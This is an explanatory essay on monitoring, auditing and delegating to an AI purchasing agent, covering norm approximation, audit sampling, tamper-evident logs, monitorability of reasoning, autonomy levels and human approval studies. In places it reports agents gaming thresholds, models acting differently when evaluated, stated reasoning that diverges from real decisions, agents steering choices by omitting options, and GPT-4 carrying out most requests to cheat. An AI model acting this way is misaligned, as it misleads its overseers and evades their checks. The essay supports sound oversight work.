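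| Check | Orders flagged | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 6,000 euros | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Total above 5,000 euros | 50 | 30 | 0 |

The better check depends on what the firm does with a flagged order. 30 false alarms would do a lot of damage if the firm suspends the agent, but if it only asks for the invoice, each one takes a few minutes.

The firm could also remove the uncertainty by collecting the delivery invoices. In the model by Bulling and colleagues, combining two monitors leaves only the runs that neither can rule out, m₁(r) ∩ m₂(r). The combination can detect violations even if neither monitor could detect any alone. For instance, the firm might require the agent to charge each order to exactly one of two budgets. A monitor that sees only one budget can't tell whether the agent charged the other, so it can't tell whether the agent complied, but a monitor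 that sees both always can.

In the main example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two must never be on the narrow stretch together. A monitor that checks only whether the left-hand car got through first will miss the case in which both cars enter and leave at the same time. Three simple monitors together catch every violation by detecting when the left-hand car enters while the other is waiting, already on the narrow stretch, or also entering. Working out whether a set of monitors is sufficient can take a lot of computation, although in theory it is no harder than a standard problem in software verification.

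### Replacing a norm with one that can be checked

Better observation may be too expensive or impossible. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) keeps the monitor as it is and replaces the norm with an approximation. The monitor can always tell whether an agent has violated the approximation, and anything that violates it also violates the original norm. The monitor will miss some violations of the original norm but will never penalise an agent that complied with it. The paper's method finds the approximation that misses the fewest violations.

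In one example, the speed limit on a stretch of ring road is 60 miles per hour, and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70. The best approximation of the limit that it can check is therefore a ban on driving at 80, so drivers at 70 go undetected. In the delivery example, the best approximation is the check for totals above 6,000 euros.

If a norm has a starting condition and a deadline, each part needs an adjustment. The monitor should treat an obligation as in force only when the starting condition certainly holds, accept anything that might fulfil it, and treat the deadline as passed only when it certainly has. For example, an agent might have to return faulty goods to a supplier within 14 days of delivery. If the monitor has a list of outgoing parcels but doesn't know their contents, it has to accept any parcel to that supplier as the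 return. For a prohibition, the monitor should count as violations only acts that are certainly forbidden, and treat the prohibition as over as soon as it might be over.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan require the approximation to work in every system that fits the known background facts, even if a simpler check would fit the behaviour so far. Suppose all the orders above the limit, and no others, have used express delivery. A check for express delivery would match all past violations, but it would wrongly flag an urgent order for a 50-euro cable sent by express delivery.

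The method also helps with vague norms. A university may require lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that the message contains a grade and some text on each part of the work. The firm could replace "get good value" with a ban on paying more than a supplier's own list price that day. Breaking this rule would almost certainly mean getting poor value, but an agent could still buy badly while following it.

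Alechina and colleagues point out that agents need to know which norms are really in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But an agent that complies only to avoid sanctions will treat 6,000 euros as its limit if it learns that the firm penalises only totals above that amount. The firm can reduce this problem by keeping the original norm in the agent's instructions, using the approximation for automatic suspensions, and asking for the invoices for some orders between 5,000 and 6,000 euros.

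### Outcomes, actions and internal controls

Checking *outcomes* usually takes the least work. Someone checks whether the shelves are full, the right toner arrived and the price was reasonable. Tomašev and colleagues list several ways to do this when the principal can't judge the result. An outside expert can inspect it, the agent can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed calculation correctly, or several agents can judge the result and earn a reward for agreeing with the majority. If those judges run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake and be rewarded for it. Outcome checks also can't show whether the agent followed the two-quote rule.

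The monitor needs a record of the agent's actions to check that rule. Tomašev and colleagues consider following the process essential when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result. A monitor can ask the agent for progress reports, or infer progress from changes in shared files and accounts. Inference is less precise, but it doesn't depend on the agent's own description of its work.

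An auditor can also examine the *internal controls* meant to keep the agent within its rules, an approach long used to supervise companies. European customs authorities, for example, certify companies as authorised economic operators (AEOs) under a scheme that aims to secure supply chains while making trade easier. The standards are "open", which according to the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration's *AEO self-assessment* means that the rules do not set them out in detail. An applicant must identify its own business risks and the procedures, instructions and inspections that cover them, decide where it needs further measures, and give reasons for leaving any risks uncovered. Dutch Customs also expects it to check regularly whether its risks have changed and its controls still work. The *AEO Compact Model* is a common framework for judging a company's administration and internal controls.

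Brigitte Burgemeestre, Joris Hulstijn and Yao-Hua Tan studied this kind of supervision as a model for software agents. *Towards an Architecture for Self-regulating Agents* uses AEO certification to examine how a change in a company's relation with its regulator affects what has to happen inside the company. It then adapts a standard design for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions so that an agent can regulate itself. Their *Agent Architectures for Compliance* (2009) refers to a Dutch framework for companies' control of their own taxes.

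According to Burgemeestre, Hulstijn and Tan, in *Value-based argumentation for justifying compliance*, a company under this regime has to convince the regulator that it is "in control". It must work out which regulations are relevant to its business, justify its control measures, and show that they work in practice. The paper formalises the audit as a dialogue in which the company defends its choices by appealing to its values, and illustrates this with a case study of safety and security measures under EU customs regulation.

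An auditor of the purchasing agent might ask why it needs a second quote only for orders above 1,000 euros. The operator could answer that the firm values speed for small orders, where a second quote saves little. The auditor might then ask how many orders fall between 950 and 1,000 euros, since a cluster there would suggest that the agent is avoiding the rule. Finally, the auditor would place a test order for 1,200 euros with one quote on file and see whether the control stops it.

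Auditing an agent's controls can reveal weaknesses before they cause a violation. For example, an auditor can disconnect the list of approved suppliers and see whether the agent stops buying or keeps going. But a control that worked during the audit may fail after the vendor installs a new model, and someone may be able to switch it off. A case study can show that the method fits customs practice, but not that companies supervised this way break fewer rules.

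Auditors of AI agents also need to distinguish controls, such as a program that blocks payment until two quotes are on file, from the agent's instructions. If all of the agent's "controls" are instructions, testing them amounts to testing the model.

### What the agent has to record

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the norm. For the purchasing agent, the records would have to include the following:

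| Type of norm | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No order above 5,000 euros | Every order, with its amount, date, supplier and goods |
| Permission limited by a list | Buy only from approved suppliers | The supplier's identity and the list as it stood that day |
| Conditional obligation | Two quotes above 1,000 euros | Both quotes, with proof that they arrived before the order |
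| Obligation with a deadline | Return faulty goods within 14 days | Dates of delivery and return, and what the parcel contained |
| Exception | Unlisted supplier if no listed one can deliver within two weeks | The listed suppliers' replies about delivery |
| Open standard | Get good value | The alternatives, their prices and the reasons for the choice |

An agent can prove that it met an obligation by producing the relevant document, such as a required second quote, as long as nobody could have created that document afterwards. Proving that it obeyed a prohibition requires complete records, because a forbidden order might be missing from the file.

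Exceptions need evidence about facts that may soon change. If a listed supplier says on Monday that it can't deliver for three weeks but has new stock by Friday, an auditor who phones on Friday will conclude that the agent had no excuse. So the agent has to save the supplier's reply when it receives it.

### How many decisions to examine

An auditor who can't examine every order can draw a random sample. If the true violation rate is *p*, the probability that *n* randomly chosen orders include no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and a sample of 299, this is

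0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

If at least 1% of the orders broke a rule, the auditor would have less than a 5% chance of finding no violations in a sample of 299. A sample with no violations therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a violation rate below 1%. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

The required sample hardly grows with the number of orders, so 299 is enough whether the agent has placed 20,000 or two million. It grows quickly as the tolerated violation rate falls, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 orders without a violation. If the auditor finds one violation among 299 orders, they can conclude only that the rate is below about 1.6%.

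The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 60% of them, finding none in 299 orders supports a violation rate below about 1.7% (1% / 0.6). The auditor also has to choose the orders at random from a complete list, without warning the agent. Real orders are better evidence than staged tests. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which advanced language models could tell they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour.

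Sampling works badly for rare, severe violations. If one of 5,000 orders sends 100,000 euros to a fraudulent shop, a random sample of 299 orders has about a 94% chance of missing it (1 − 299/5,000). To have a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would have to examine 4,750 orders. The same agent might also skip the second quote in 1% of orders, at a cost of 50 euros each time. These 50 violations would cost 2,500 euros in total, far less than the fraud, but the sample would probably include at least one of them.

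The firm can examine every order above a certain amount, every first order from a new supplier, and a sample of the rest. It needs a control that blocks any act that would be unacceptable even once, and the auditor should test that control directly.

A clean sample also describes only the period it comes from. If the vendor changes the model in June, orders from May are weak evidence of compliance in July. Violations can cluster, for instance when a hidden instruction on one website misleads the agent for an afternoon. A clean audit in March doesn't rule out a cluster like this in April.

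### Whether the records can be trusted

These checks can be no more reliable than the records they use. An agent that writes its own log can leave out an order by mistake or because the order broke a rule. It is safer for the payment system and the mail server to record what passes through them, so that the auditor can compare the sources. If the bank made 412 payments and the agent's log lists 409 orders, somebody has to explain the other three. The comparison doesn't help with acts that only one system could have recorded, such as a promise the agent made in a supplier's chat window.

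The agent also shouldn't be able to alter the log. One common technique is to add a code to each entry, computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. Anyone who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so the firm should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents publish important milestones on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can easily rewrite. Neither method ensures that an entry is true when it is recorded, so the log could still contain a quote that the agent invented.

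A record also has to identify who acted. If five sub-agents share a login, the supplier's records attribute all their orders to one account, which is another reason to give each agent its own credential. Chains of agents are harder to check because the manager may have no right to inspect an agent that her own agent hired. Under the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, the purchasing agent would monitor the toner agent and send the manager a signed report on its work. The manager would check how well the purchasing agent monitors others, or rely on an independent body that certifies its monitoring. The signature establishes who wrote the report, but the report will omit any unapproved purchase that the purchasing agent failed to notice.

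Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that users must be able to identify what an agent did, under which authority and by what logic, but don't need to understand its technical design. By this standard, a chain of delegation can be too complicated to oversee even when every party in it keeps perfect records.

Full records can also expose private information. An order for a special chair may reveal an employee's back condition, and a log of all quotes may reveal a supplier's confidential prices. The firm could have a trusted service inspect the records and confirm only whether the agent kept its rules. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let an agent prove a statement about data without revealing the data. The agent could prove that it chose the lower of two quotes while keeping both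 prices secret. The proof would show that it compared the two numbers correctly, but not that they came from real suppliers. Producing such proofs also takes extra time and computing power.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. An auditor might read, for example, that the agent chose a supplier because it could deliver on Thursday. Such reasoning would be useful evidence of whether the agent met an open standard such as "get good value", where the reasons matter. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes does not always match the process that produced its decision.

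An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the facts. If the agent says it chose a supplier for its fast delivery, the auditor can rerun the decision several times with a later delivery date and everything else the same. If the agent chooses that supplier just as often and gives some other reason, delivery speed probably wasn't decisive. This takes more effort than reading the explanation, so it suits disputed or expensive orders better than routine ones.

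An agent's written reasoning can give investigators leads. In the AISI follow-up on Mythos 5, it showed that the model often treated real targets as part of a simulation, which a list of its network connections could not have shown. The reasoning is weaker evidence when it contains nothing suspicious, because an agent may break a rule without mentioning it. Training a model to write acceptable explanations may also change the explanations more than the behaviour.

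How much an observer can learn from a model's reasoning, which researchers call *monitorability*, may also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra. A firm that relies on written reasoning should therefore retest monitorability whenever the vendor changes the model. It should also keep independent records of quotes and payments, which it can still use if the reasoning becomes less informative.

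### Splitting tasks until each part can be verified

If nobody can verify a task as a whole, the principal can divide it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a market in which agents do this under a rule they call *contract-first decomposition*. An agent may delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, the agent splits the task until the parts match the available checks, such as automated tests for software.

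The instruction "Equip the branch office well" is too vague to verify. The purchasing agent could divide it into specific purchases: ten desks of a given size, ten chairs that meet a safety standard and two printers that accept the firm's toner, each by a certain date and below a certain price. A clerk could then check nearly all of these requirements with a tape measure and the delivery notes.

This method takes more work as the number of parts grows, because each part needs a specification, an agreement and a check. The parts also have to fit together. The desks and chairs can each meet their specifications, yet the armrests may not fit under the desktops. If every pair of parts needs its own check, *n* parts require n(n − 1)/2 checks, or 10 for five parts and 190 for twenty. In practice, many pairs don't affect each other, but somebody has to know which pairs do.

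Some goals can't be divided into parts that can each be verified. Whether the staff like working in the new office depends on their taste and on how everything looks together, which no list of measurements can capture. A principal who insists on verifiable parts may get an office that meets every specification but that nobody likes. Tomašev and colleagues expect subjective tasks, such as designing an attractive logo, to need a person who says what they want and responds to successive drafts.

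Tomašev and colleagues also warn that users with little money may have to accept unchecked work, and that agents competing on price and speed have a reason to skip expensive checks. They propose a minimum level of reliability for all users and mandatory checks for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions.

Splitting a task can even make some violations harder to detect. Tomašev and colleagues note that someone with an illegal aim can divide it into parts that each look harmless, as with a split purchase, so an agent or monitor examining only one part finds nothing wrong. Whoever verifies the parts therefore also needs a monitor that can examine them together, which may conflict with the privacy of the agents and firms that carry them out.

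## How much discretion to leave the agent, and what human approval adds

The purchasing agent has information about each order that the manager lacks, such as today's prices and how fast the third floor is using up toner. Its aims may also differ from hers. A vendor that hears complaints about empty shelves but never about full ones may build an agent that orders too much. Giving the agent more discretion lets the manager benefit more from its information but also exposes her more to its bias.

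### A model of the trade-off

Economists usually analyse this problem with a model that Bengt Holmström published in 1984. In Anesi and Seidmann's restatement (*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, 2009), the agent observes the state of the world *t*, while the principal knows only that *t* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants the decision *d* to equal *t*, and the agent wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is the agent's bias. The principal's loss is (*d* − *t*)². She can't pay the agent to behave differently, so she can only choose which decisions to allow.

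Let *t* be the toner the firm needs this month, in hundreds of boxes, and let *b* be 0.1, so that the agent always wants ten boxes too many. If the manager leaves the agent no discretion and orders 50 boxes every month, her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With full discretion, the agent always orders ten boxes too many, and her loss is 0.1² = 0.010.

She can also let the agent order what it likes up to 90 boxes. When the firm needs 80 or fewer, the agent still orders ten too many. When the firm needs more than 80, the agent orders exactly 90, which is never more than ten boxes off. The expected loss is

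0.8 × 0.1² + ∫ (0.9 − t)² dt from 0.8 to 1 = 0.0080 + 0.0007 = 0.0087.

The best cap is 90 boxes. In the months when the cap applies, the order is the same whatever the agent knows, so the cap should equal the average need in those months. Those needs range from 80 to 100 boxes and average 90. For any bias b up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 − b and the loss is b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias | Loss with no discretion | Loss with full discretion | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
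|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.1, nearly all the gain comes from letting the agent use what it knows, and the cap adds little. At 0.3, full discretion is worse than none, but capped discretion beats both. At 0.5, the agent wants at least 50 boxes even when the firm needs none, so under the best cap it orders 50 every month, the same as if the manager had placed a standing order.

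A cap isn't always the best limit. Anesi and Seidmann find that when the same problem has a finite number of possible states, the principal may want to rule out intermediate decisions as well as high ones. If the firm needs either nothing or 100 boxes, an unrestricted agent with a bias of ten orders 10 or 110. If the manager allows only 0 or 100, the agent picks the right number every time, because it is the closest allowed number to the one the agent wants. Courts similarly try to stop jurors from using a lesser charge as a compromise by instructing them to convict on it only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

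A principal can be better off with an agent that knows less. With a bias of 0.2, the best cap leaves a loss of 0.029. The loss falls to 0.021 if the agent has the same bias but can tell only whether the firm needs more or fewer than 50 boxes, and may order only 25 or 75. When the firm needs fewer than 50, the agent expects a need of 25 and would like to order 45, which is closer to 25 than to 75, so it orders 25. When the firm needs more than 50, it orders 75. This rule would work less well with the better-informed agent, which would order 75 whenever the firm needed more than 30.

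These calculations assume that the manager knows how often each level of need occurs. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) derives a good rule for when she doesn't. The rule is partly random, and it permits a default and a range of higher actions, with a gap between them. For example, the firm might let the agent order the usual 40 boxes or anything from 60 to 90, but not 45. The agent then can't add a few boxes each month, and it will order more than 40 only when the need it sees makes 60 look better.

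The manager may not know the bias either. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or do harm. A harmful AI has to give reports that a helpful one could also have given, because any other report would expose it. The paper examines how to restrict the AI's information and discretion to limit the damage a harmful one can do. This assumption is much more pessimistic than a fixed preference for ten extra boxes, and it suits an agent with access to the firm's bank account better than one that counts toner.

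### Who really decides

The manager could keep the final decision by having the agent propose each order and wait for her approval. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why this may change little. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims aren't too far apart, she does better to approve his proposal than to risk choosing something worse.

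In their model, the principal learns what the options are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her favourite option, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, she accepts its proposal, which is worth αB on average, where α measures how well their aims agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before counting the cost of her effort, she can therefore expect

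EB + (1 − E)eαB.

With E = 0.2, e = 0.9 and α = 0.8, the manager makes the choice herself in 20% of cases, approves the agent's choice in 72%, and buys nothing in the remaining 8%. She gains 0.776B on average. If she rejected every proposal she hadn't studied, she would gain only 0.2B. So approving without checking is reasonable when she knows little, and training her to be more diligent won't change that unless it also gives her more information or time.

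When a manager is overworked or a decision is urgent, real authority shifts towards the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who first look into the accounts when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. A manager who gets an approval request only when the agent is ready to pay is in the same position.

The other half of their argument applies less clearly to software. They find that close supervision makes a subordinate less willing to look for good projects, since the superior may overrule him. There is no obvious reason why a purchasing program would compare fewer suppliers just because a manager might reject its choice. A firm can therefore keep formal authority over software without making it search less, though supervision still takes the manager's time.

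An agent can also gain real authority by choosing what to show the manager. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies this theory to AI systems that support decisions, points out that a system can end up in control by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal sign-off. If the agent shows three suppliers and leaves out a fourth, it has largely secured the result it prefers, even though the manager chooses freely among the three. The firm could have a second agent argue for an alternative, at least for expensive orders.

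### Levels of autonomy

Human approval can range from every decision to none, with several ways to divide the work in between. Engineers have used graded scales for this since Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. Car makers and regulators use a similar scale for self-driving vehicles.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their five levels on the role left to the user. Applied to the purchasing firm, they look like this:

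| Level | The manager's role | How the purchase works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans the purchase and asks the agent to compare prices. |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent divide up the purchases, and she can take over any of them. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the purchase and asks her which printers the staff prefer. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or when an order is on her list of consequential actions. |
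| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and switch the agent off, but can't redirect it. |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. But similar level names can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person asks it to. In Feng's scheme, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative, so a contract that promises only "consultant-level autonomy" could describe either arrangement.

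Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and which tools it has. For example, a highly capable agent can still ask before each step, and a simple agent with only a calculator can run without supervision. They suggest level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. Level 5 may suit closed test environments, or tasks so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

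They also propose *autonomy certificates*, in which an outside body confirms that an agent operates at a given level and no higher. To find the level, testers would first run the agent without help, then let a user approve, advise or collaborate in successive rounds until the agent reaches a required success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed often enough. A principal also has to consider what happens when the agent fails, because one that completes 95% of purchases unaided might pass at level 5 even if each failure empties the account.

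The difference between levels 4 and 5 can also be smaller than it looks. Feng and colleagues, for example, consider an agent that can earn money on its own about as risky as one that can do so once a user clicks to approve. Whether the approval step lowers the risk depends on what the user does before clicking.

### Which decisions to hand over

The same agent can have different levels of discretion for different decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to set the level case by case. It proves that a principal should be willing to delegate *every* decision to an agent only if their values are almost identical. For a particular set of problems, though, a more capable but imperfectly aligned agent may be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one that can do little.

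Three properties of a decision matter most. One is whether anybody can reverse it. Another is how bad the result could be, and the last is whether someone can check the result with much less effort than it took to produce. Purchases by the firm might end up as follows:

| Decision | Reversible? | Likely worst loss | Easy to check? | The manager's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder paper from a listed supplier | Yes, by returning it | 200 euros | Yes | Observer |
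| Choose printers for a new office | Partly | 3,000 euros | Only with the staff's help | Consultant |
| Pay a new supplier 4,000 euros in advance | No | 4,000 euros | Yes, with a phone call | Approver |
| Sign a five-year service contract | No | 60,000 euros | No, it takes a lawyer | Operator |

Human approval suits the advance payment because a short check can prevent a loss that nobody could undo. It doesn't suit the service contract, because a manager who sees only the finished contract would need hours to decide whether to sign it, so she should be involved while the terms can still be changed.

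Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on its models, Anthropic found that about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, often without information about the wider system, and half of the actions came from software engineering. If the figure is roughly right, a principal could require human approval only for irreversible actions and rarely interrupt people. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to test before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

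### What approvers catch

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. The same Anthropic study looked at users of Claude Code, which by default asked for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

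Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise, but now do so by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The numbers fit that interpretation, but they also fit others. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction, and some may have changed a default they found annoying. The statistics also count every interruption, whether or not it came in time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while others interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

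The agent supervised itself to some extent by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so a later experiment that measured what approvers catch is useful additional evidence.

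Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, run through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker that reviews each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

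The human approvers did worst on the 116 dangerous commands that the checker let through, catching only six of them, about 5%. Requiring commands to pass both checks would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

There is reason to expect a careful employee to do better than the testers, who weren't protecting their own work and had nothing to lose. The study also measured only one kind of task, and its publisher was about to make the automated checker the default. A high block rate is less useful if the checker also stops many harmless commands. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about one session in ten included a refusal. But people approved 97% of permission requests in everyday use, too. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approvers weren't necessarily careless, but at that rate an approver spends nearly all her time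 confirming that nothing is wrong.

Older research on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, found the same weakness in other settings. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when it contradicted correct instruments and their own training. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

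A firm can use the detection rate to estimate what approval is worth. Suppose one order in a thousand is fraudulent and costs the firm 5,000 euros, so the expected loss is 5 euros per order. Checking an order takes a clerk two minutes, which costs 1 euro. A clerk who caught every fraud would save 5 euros per order, but one who caught 13.6% would save only 68 cents, less than the 1 euro spent on the check. For orders where a fraud would cost 50,000 euros, the same inattentive clerk would save 6.80 euros per order, more than the check costs. The firm should therefore ask for approval where potential losses are large, and if it makes fewer requests, it can spend more than two minutes on each.

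The value of human approval also depends on what people are asked to approve. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual actions. Some of the rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user preferred. Still, a person reviewing a plan has something to decide and can compare it with what she wanted. Anthropic continues to recommend that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

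### When the principal prefers not to know

In the models so far, the trouble comes from the agent's aims. But a principal can also use an agent's discretion to get something she wouldn't openly ask for. For example, a manager might tell the agent to cut toner costs by 30% "somehow" without telling it to buy from unlisted suppliers, though she may suspect that it will.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used dice to test whether people are more dishonest when they delegate to a machine. Participants privately observed ten rolls and received one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule stating what to report for each number, others chose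 example reports for the machine to learn from, and the rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were nearly the same. The percentages aren't perfectly comparable because turning a dial is different from writing a rule, but the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers directly. The dial made the temptation unusually visible by offering profit as the alternative to accuracy. An instruction like "keep the shelves stocked" is just as open, but the manager who gives it has little to gain from dishonesty.

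In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat fully, even though they could earn a bonus for complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. When the task was to report income for tax, the figures were 26% for human agents and 61% for GPT-4.

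These results support O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's point that people may refuse orders an obedient agent would carry out, a benefit that approval statistics don't measure. Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings, ranging from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting the dice. They placed each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's instructions. The flat ban at the end of the participant's instructions worked best, though it didn't stop all cheating. All four models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. A manager who wants the agent to cheat won't add such a ban herself, so someone above her has to attach it to every instruction she sends.

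### Meaningful human control

A person can click "approve" without exercising real control, so an account of human control needs to define what real control requires. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), in response to the debate over autonomous weapons. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

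The purchasing agent would meet the tracking condition if it stopped ordering toner once the firm had sold the printer and refused a cheap supplier that endangered its workers. It would meet the tracing condition if the manager who set its goals knew its weaknesses and accepted responsibility for its orders. Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual orders. Having a clerk approve every order would not satisfy either condition if the clerk didn't know how the agent chooses suppliers.

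The case for this standard is that it directs attention to the agent's design, the choice of its goals and the training of its users, where people can still change many decisions at once. But it is hard to measure whether an agent meets the standard. The manager, the finance director and the staff may have conflicting reasons, and the tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons the agent should follow. Testing the condition also takes repeated runs with changed facts, as when an auditor checks an agent's stated reasons.

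Critics of human oversight object, more practically, that a nominal overseer shifts the blame without adding control. When a fraudulent order goes through, the log shows which clerk approved it, and the blame tends to fall on the nearest human. The people who chose the agent and gave the clerk 400 requests a day then have less reason to change anything. If the clerk performed like Anthropic's testers, she would have approved about 86 of every 100 dangerous orders, so her approval would be very weak evidence that anyone had judged them.

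This is a strong objection to approval as many firms practise it, but a firm can test whether it applies. It can plant bad orders among the real ones and count how many the clerk stops, as the finance director did with the audit agent. It can also check whether she sees the quotes, has time to read them and can refuse an order without getting into trouble. If she fails the test even under these conditions, the firm should stop counting her approval as a safeguard and use a payment block or an automated check instead.

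### What the EU requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that buys toner would normally fall outside this category, but the article would matter if the firm used the same software to shortlist job candidates.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

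- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

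These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

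Article 14 requires that a human overseer be able to interpret the system's output and override it, so merely clicking to approve isn't enough. But it sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, and being aware of automation bias may not prevent it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, in most cases nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25%, which is still fewer than one reviewer would catch with enough time and information to find half of them.

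## How responsibility is assigned after a violation

The purchasing agent orders toner for 3,000 euros from a web shop that isn't on the approved list. Three software monitors from different vendors check every order before payment, and two must object to block it. None objects. The payment system also alerts the manager to the first order from any new supplier and gives her an hour to cancel it, but she stopped reading the alerts in the spring. The shop turns out to be a fraud, and the toner never arrives.

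Each party can blame another. The agent's vendor can argue that the monitors exist to catch such orders. Each monitor's vendor can argue that a single objection would have changed nothing, and the manager can argue that she had four programs to rely on.

### How close each party came to preventing the loss

The simplest test for a cause is whether the loss would have happened without it. Without the agent's order there would have been no loss, so the order is a cause. By the same test, no single monitor's silence is a cause, because one objection would not have stopped the payment. That is hard to accept, since any two of the monitors could have stopped it by objecting.

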